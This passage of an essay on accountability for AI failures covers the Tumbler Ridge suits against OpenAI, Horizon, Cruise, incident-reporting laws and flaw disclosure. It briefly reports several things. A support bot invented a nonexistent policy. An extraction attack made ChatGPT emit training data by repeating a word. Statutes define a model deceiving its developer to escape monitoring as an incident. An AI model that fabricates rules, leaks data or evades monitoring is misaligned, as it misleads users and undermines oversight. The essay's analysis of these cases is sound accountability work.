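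A dispute over a mass shooting shows how much the parties care about who can read the logs. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Survivors, relatives and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 but did not alert the police, and she opened another. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" about not alerting the police.

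On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations sealed, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and an American law on stored communications. The judge found that neither the police nor the province had asked for sealing, that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, and that OpenAI had not shown that the American law applied to ChatGPT. She allowed narrow redactions, including advice about weapons and explosives, and ordered the rest released on 8 December. Unlike the earlier New York Times orders, which concerned millions of users with no part in the lawsuit, this order covers the chats of the person whose conduct is at the centre of the case.

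The ruling decided only who may read the chats. On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. The company argued that it has no "special duty to warn" like the one California's Supreme Court established in 1976 for psychotherapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person. It also accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, and said ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

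Those totals probably won't decide the motion. At this stage a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would give them a remedy. If the case continues, both the refusals and the requests that ChatGPT answered will be relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Many refusals would be a poor defence if ChatGPT also gave a few harmful answers that OpenAI could have prevented. The claim about the police depends instead on records of what OpenAI's staff saw when they banned the account and why they decided not to call anyone.

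### Horizon and the presumption that computers are right

In these lawsuits, individuals want to see records that a company holds. The danger is greater when a company uses its own records to accuse someone. Britain's Post Office did this with Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system it introduced from 1999. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office blamed the self-employed sub-postmaster who ran it. British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on the system.

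Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts returned to presuming that a computer works unless someone produces evidence that it doesn't. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence about Horizon. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, defended himself without a lawyer in a 2006 civil case and could not prove that Horizon was wrong. The court ordered him to repay about £26,000, and he faced £321,000 in legal costs.

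A group of sub-postmasters won their case in 2019. The judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Post Office had resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors, which became important evidence. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024, and the government began reviewing the presumption in January 2025.

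The loan officer is in a similar position to a sub-postmaster. Suppose the bank's log contains no review of the customer's reply, but the officer says the review took place. The log may be right, but before relying on it, the bank should give the officer the review software's error history and the names of everyone who could alter its records, and check whether other officers' reviews have gone missing. An unbroken hash chain would not disprove the officer's account, since the software may never have recorded the click.

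The new European presumptions instead count against the company that controls the system. This is fairer because the company can rebut them with records that the other side lacks.

### Can anyone be responsible for what a learning machine does?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can be to blame for what such a system does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. A machine that learns follows rules that its makers did not write and that neither they nor its operator can fully predict. Matthias concludes that the makers and the operator lack the control that responsibility requires, so it would be unjust to blame them, and there is nobody else to blame.

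The argument partly applies to a language model. No engineer could have predicted that the assistant would say yes to this customer at 14:32 on 14 May. But the bank could predict that some answers would be wrong, measure how often, and decide whether to charge a fee based on the assistant's answers. People are responsible for many risks whose individual outcomes they can't foresee. A lorry company doesn't know which driver will crash, but it is still at fault if it never services the brakes.

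Institutions can also assign duties before anything goes wrong, so that someone is answerable whatever the model does. California adopted a version of this approach in AB 316, a law that took effect in January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

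This reply works better for compensation than for blame. A strict-liability rule can make the bank compensate a customer even when every employee took proper care, but it doesn't make any of them blameworthy. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that culpability is only one of the things people may lack after a failure. They may also lack an explanation, a public account from the institution, or someone who felt obliged to prevent the harm beforehand. Compensating the customer for the fee provides none of these. The mortgage case has no real culpability gap, since somebody should have kept the page current or given someone else the job. The 1% of errors that remain when the page is current come closer to Matthias's case, particularly if no affordable precaution would have removed them.

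### When the nearest person takes the blame

One risk of assigning duties in advance is that a company can assign them to whoever is easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

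A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits her description closely. An Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, who was supposed to monitor the car, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

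Elish warns about where blame tends to go, but doesn't show that operators are innocent. Vasquez did look away, and McGee admitted fault in the Tesla case, though the *Benavides* jury still assigned part of the fault to Tesla, which had designed the system. Judging the bank's loan officer fairly means comparing what the bank asked for with what it made possible. An officer who had the time, training and current rules but skipped the check is at fault. If the bank supplied none of these and kept the check mainly so that it could point to a human, the officer is a crumple zone.

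### Investigating without blame

The National Transportation Safety Board also investigated the Tempe crash, with the aim of preventing another. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when the car mostly drove itself. The software had not been designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings. These findings gave engineers and managers several problems to fix, beyond the operator's offence, which the guilty plea settled.

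Aviation protects this kind of inquiry by law. Under international rules, accident investigators should not apportion blame or liability. American law bars parties from using the board's reports as evidence in a claim for damages, though they can obtain the underlying facts in other ways. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

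These protections exist because people who fear punishment say less. AI companies have some reason to fear that their disclosures will be used against them. Bernard and Hendrix note that the October complaints against OpenAI cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and that Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A lawyer who reads those complaints may well advise the next company to publish less. American courts reduce one such risk by refusing to treat a later repair as proof of negligence or a defect. The protection is incomplete, because a repair can still be evidence on other disputed points, such as who controlled the system. The German court in Hamm treated the chatbot company's quick fix as evidence that the company controlled the system.

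But the evidence that openness increases legal costs is weaker than many lawyers assume. In a 2010 paper, Allen Kachalia and colleagues studied what happened after the University of Michigan's hospitals began to admit medical errors and offer compensation. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.75. The researchers compared the hospitals only with their own past, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan at the time, so the policy may not have caused the whole decline. The results are still evidence against the idea that admitting a mistake inevitably attracts more lawsuits.

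Litigation also uncovers evidence that a voluntary inquiry might miss. The Post Office disclosed the error log because it was being sued, and the plaintiffs' researcher searched the Tesla's computer because a trial was coming. A no-blame investigation can replace the pressure of a lawsuit only if investigators can compel companies to hand over evidence, as air-accident investigators can. No AI investigator has comparable powers over every provider and deployer.

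The two kinds of inquiry can share one factual record. Logs, versions, prompts and replay results should be available to both safety investigators and courts, since producing them doesn't require anyone to confess. Staff statements to safety investigators deserve more protection, unless the staff acted recklessly or concealed evidence. If the loan officer admits to skipping reviews because the queue was unmanageable, the bank learns about a fault that may affect thousands of customers. If the bank dismisses the officer for admitting it, the next officer will learn to hide the problem by marking applications as reviewed without reading them.

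## Reporting the findings and putting things right for users

A court, a regulator and the customer may all ask the bank what happened, and each needs to be able to check the bank's answer. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, a March 2026 article in The Regulatory Review, proposes a short case file on a single decision that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end.

### What a checkable case file contains

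The file starts with a time-stamped account that covers the input, the system's output, any edits by staff and the action that followed. At the bank, these are the customer's question, the assistant's answer of yes, the fee and the underwriters' refusal. The file must also identify the system in use at the time, including the model, the system prompt, the main settings and the approvals for important changes. For 14 May, that includes version 41 of the system prompt and any approval for the edit two days earlier.

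The file also needs what the article calls a chain of reliance, which lists the inputs that shaped the outcome and where they came from. The main input here is version 6 of the policy page. The file then names the person responsible for review and lists the checks done and the reasons for anything the bank changed afterwards.

The article gives the example of a firm that uses AI to sort customer complaints. A reviewer asks why one safety complaint got a low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no record that connects the complaint, the AI's output, any human review and the final decision.

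The article recommends finding such gaps early with a "proof drill", in which staff from several departments regularly reconstruct one recent case within a time limit. It suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. A failed drill doesn't prove wrongdoing, but someone should fix the gap and repeat the drill. The regulator, not the bank, should choose the case. One case is not enough, because if a tenth of the bank's cases lack a vital record, a single random drill will miss the problem 90% of the time.

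### A specimen finding

The bank has to add its test results to the case file and state how far each one can be trusted, because even a complete file doesn't establish why the assistant said yes. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, the firm's report grades each claim by the investigator's access. It assigns high confidence to the provider's analysis of its own model, medium to the firm's reconstruction, and low to what outsiders observed. But a provider with full access can do a weak analysis. The bank's finding below, which uses the invented test results, therefore grades each claim by the evidence for it.

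| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| On 14 May the assistant told a customer with eighteen months of accounts that she qualified | The full log entry, which matches a hash sent to an outside auditor that night | High |
| The model had received the old one-year rule | The assembled prompt and the policy page's edit history | High |
| The old page makes this error more common | 12 wrong answers in 200 replays with the old page, 2 in 200 with the current one | High for the model tested in June; the provider has not confirmed that it is the same as in May |
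| The old page caused this customer's wrong answer | The replays attribute about 83% of such errors to the page, but the 95% interval runs from about a quarter to 96% | Moderate |
| The prompt edit of 12 May caused it | With the old page, 12 wrong answers in 200 after the edit and 11 before it | Low, though a small effect remains possible |
| No loan officer reviewed the reply | The review log has no entry, but nobody has checked the review software for faults | Moderate |
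| A review would have caught the error | Nobody has established which version of the rule the officers were using | Not established |

The bank should state its conclusions about fault separately, because a reader may accept all these facts and still disagree about who had a duty to update the page.

### How Cruise's incomplete account misled regulators

A report can mislead even when every statement in it is true. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

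Cruise's early public statements described the other driver's collision and its own car's braking, but left out the dragging. Staff knew about it before they met regulators the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, they planned to play a video of the crash and let regulators see the dragging for themselves. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly, and the staff didn't mention the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

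In an account that left out the dragging, the Cruise car seemed to have been caught up in someone else's crash, and an engineer who read only that account would have had no reason to look for a fault in Cruise's software. The dragging showed that there had been a second failure, in that software. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it pulled over instead of staying where it was.

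California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had intended to deceive them. But in 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a \$500,000 fine. It also paid NHTSA \$1.5 million. The admission deserves more weight than the law firm's findings, because Cruise was paying the firm.

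The bank could similarly mislead people by announcing that it had found and corrected an outdated page. The announcement would be true, but it would not mention the missing review or the two wrong answers in 200 that remained after the correction.

### What companies must report to the authorities

The main rules on reporting AI incidents come from the European Union, California and New York. The table covers the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, whose providers can follow a voluntary EU code of practice. It also covers SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

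| | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public sees | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | No routine publication of reports | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 or later in practice |
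| AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | The same harms; the code adds serious security breaches, such as stolen weights | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days | No routine publication of reports | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
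| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |

Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over a billion dollars.

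The mortgage customer's lost fee is far below these thresholds. It would not normally count as a serious incident under the AI Act either, unless the errors broke a law that protects fundamental rights, for example by discriminating against an ethnic group. These rules help governments watch for disasters, but nearly all ordinary wrong answers fall outside them.

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendment that delayed the high-risk rules covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the delayed sections include the test for whether a system is high-risk. Until that test applies, it is unclear which providers Article 73 binds, so a company would have good grounds for arguing that it need not report yet.

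The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report incidents as an early-warning system that should reveal harmful patterns. Companies therefore can't wait until they are certain of the cause. The Act's time limit starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and a first report may be incomplete. Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Rolling back the system before then could therefore break the law as well as destroy evidence.

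California's reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, while New York's starts when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. New York's wording makes it harder for a company to gain time by postponing its conclusion.

Under the EU's code, providers of general-purpose models should send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Providers that haven't signed the code still have a duty to report under the Act. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That removes one reason not to report, but a claimant's lawyer could still look for useful facts in a report that became public.

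*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face security incident involving OpenAI's models was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition requires harm to have occurred, so an alarming near miss could fall outside it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

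The public will learn little from the reports developers file in California and New York, because both states exempt them from public-records laws and California's first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. New York's attorney general can seek up to \$1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to \$3 million for each later one, but the law gives injured people no right to sue over a missing report.

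### Whether Washington could override the state rules

No federal statute has displaced either state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that the main federal attempts to do so were the December 2025 executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement.

The current text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. New York's 72-hour deadline would probably survive under that version, though somebody would have to decide what counts as stricter. Both states have also prepared for a federal system, since each can let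 developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard.

### How people outside a company can report a failure

The customer can report the case herself without waiting for the bank. California and New York must both let the public report critical safety incidents, but officials don't have to review those reports, and her case would not qualify as one of these incidents. She could submit it to the AI Incident Database, where editors group accounts of the same event into one entry. They work mostly from published sources, so a private complaint that no journalist has covered is hard for them to verify and include.

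The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for AI incidents. In 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, so that countries could compare their records. The European Commission says it wants its own reporting to be compatible with both. A shared form makes reports easier to combine, but it doesn't give outsiders access to facts that only the company has.

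Nobody knows what share of AI failures these databases miss, but it is probably very large. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, a year in which hundreds of millions of people used chatbots. Medicine shows how incomplete voluntary reporting can be. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94% went unreported. The figure for AI could be higher or lower, and the people affected often find a wrong answer harder to recognise than a side effect such as a rash.

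Even mandatory reporting systems can produce uneven data. In a 2025 study of AI medical devices in the United States, Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports of problems to 823 devices. Nearly all the reports were about a handful of products. The other devices may have been safer, but a lack of reports can't establish that.

Published entries also tend to lack the details an investigator most needs, such as the exact model version, the system prompt or the retrieved passages, because a newspaper usually can't report them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 entries and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable. If the old policy page misled 20 applicants over two months, an editor may not even know whether to count one incident or 20.

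In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a presentation to a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, Turri (2026) suggests a mandatory federal repository of first-hand reports, a channel that removes the names of people who report, and a register of systems compiled before anything goes wrong. In the mortgage case, the register would have let an outsider find out which model the bank used. Reports can still be checked if a trusted body knows who sent them before it removes the names, as NASA does with reports from pilots.

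### Reporting flaws before anyone is harmed

A researcher may find a flaw before it harms anyone. In 2023 a group led by Milad Nasr discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The group told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. Software researchers call this coordinated disclosure. It gives the company time to fix the flaw without letting it keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

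Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI needs a reliable system for reporting flaws. They propose a standard form on which researchers record the affected versions, how to reproduce the flaw and how common it is. Providers would run disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company that might be affected, since a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on another.

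They also want legal safe harbours, which are promises that a company won't sue researchers or close their accounts for testing in good faith under agreed rules. Without such a promise, a researcher may have to break an assistant's terms of use to show that it gives dangerous advice. A malicious user could claim to be a researcher, so the rules have to limit what testers may do with private data and when they may publish. A prosecutor could still bring charges despite the company's promise.

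A useful flaw report on the mortgage assistant would contain the exact question, the dates and the number of attempts, including those that produced correct answers. A consumer group could have sent one to the bank in April, weeks before this customer asked her question.

### What affected users need

Reports to authorities and databases don't repair the harm to the customer. The table lists what she needs, what the law requires and what companies have provided in real cases.

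| Need | What the law requires | What companies have provided |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | No general EU or US duty to tell users that an AI's answer was wrong | Anthropic and OpenAI published general accounts of their faults |
| Her own record | In the EU, a copy of her personal data on request | ChatGPT and Claude let users export conversations |
| An explanation | In the EU, for certain automated decisions; in the US, reasons for refusing credit | Anthropic published causes, dates and some error rates |
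| Human review | In the EU, for significant decisions made solely by automated means | Cursor's co-founder answered complaints about its support bot |
| Correction | In the EU, of inaccurate personal data | Cursor disowned a rule its bot had invented |
| Compensation | If a court finds the company liable | Cursor refunded a user; Air Canada paid after a tribunal's order |
| A test against recurrence | No specific test; providers of high-risk systems must monitor and correct them once the delayed rules apply | OpenAI promised to check for sycophancy before launches |

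A company can put some things right quickly. In April 2025 the email support bot for Cursor, a programming tool, told users that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed, and some users said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, publicly corrected the answer, said the company had refunded the user who complained, and promised to label AI replies in email support. He did this without a lawsuit, though the complaint had already attracted wide attention online.

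The bank should also look for customers who haven't complained. If 2,000 self-employed people a year ask about eligibility, about 330 asked in April and May, while the old page was in use. At the measured error rate of 6%, about 20 were wrongly told they were eligible. The bank can find them in its logs, send each one the correct rule, and refund their fees without making them prove what the assistant told them. A refund won't be enough for everyone, since a customer may have turned down another lender because she trusted the answer.

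Explanation rights are of little use in this case. The bank can truthfully explain the refusal by citing its two-year rule, but the customer also wants to know why the assistant said yes. Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle people to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but the underwriters didn't rely on the assistant when they refused her. For the same reason, she probably can't use the GDPR's right to human intervention, which covers decisions made solely by automated means. The bank can still voluntarily offer her an explanation and a human review. The reviewer should have the current rules and the power to order a refund, and should not be the officer whose review is in question.

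Correcting the error also has to preserve the evidence. The bank should replace the policy page and send the customer an accurate answer, but it shouldn't edit the original reply in its log. It can add a linked entry noting that the reply was wrong, so anyone who later reads the conversation sees both.

American protections vary by state and can change before anyone benefits from them. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law based on notices. The privacy group EPIC, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, says the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements."

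To keep the fault from returning, the bank should first check the retrieval store. A nightly program can compare each policy page in the store with the current official version and raise an alarm if they differ. The check involves no language model or random variation, and it would have caught the old page on 1 April, six weeks before the customer's question.

The bank also needs to test the assistant's replies after every change, and regularly in between in case the provider changes the model. It could send the customer's question 200 times with the current documents, for about \$4.80 in input. The bank can't require a perfect score, because the assistant's remaining 1% failure rate would produce at least one wrong answer in 87% of such tests. The threshold of seven wrong answers from the bisection example would work here too, and would cause a false alarm in only about 0.4% of tests. Staff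 should vary the wording so that a repair that works only for this customer's exact question doesn't pass.
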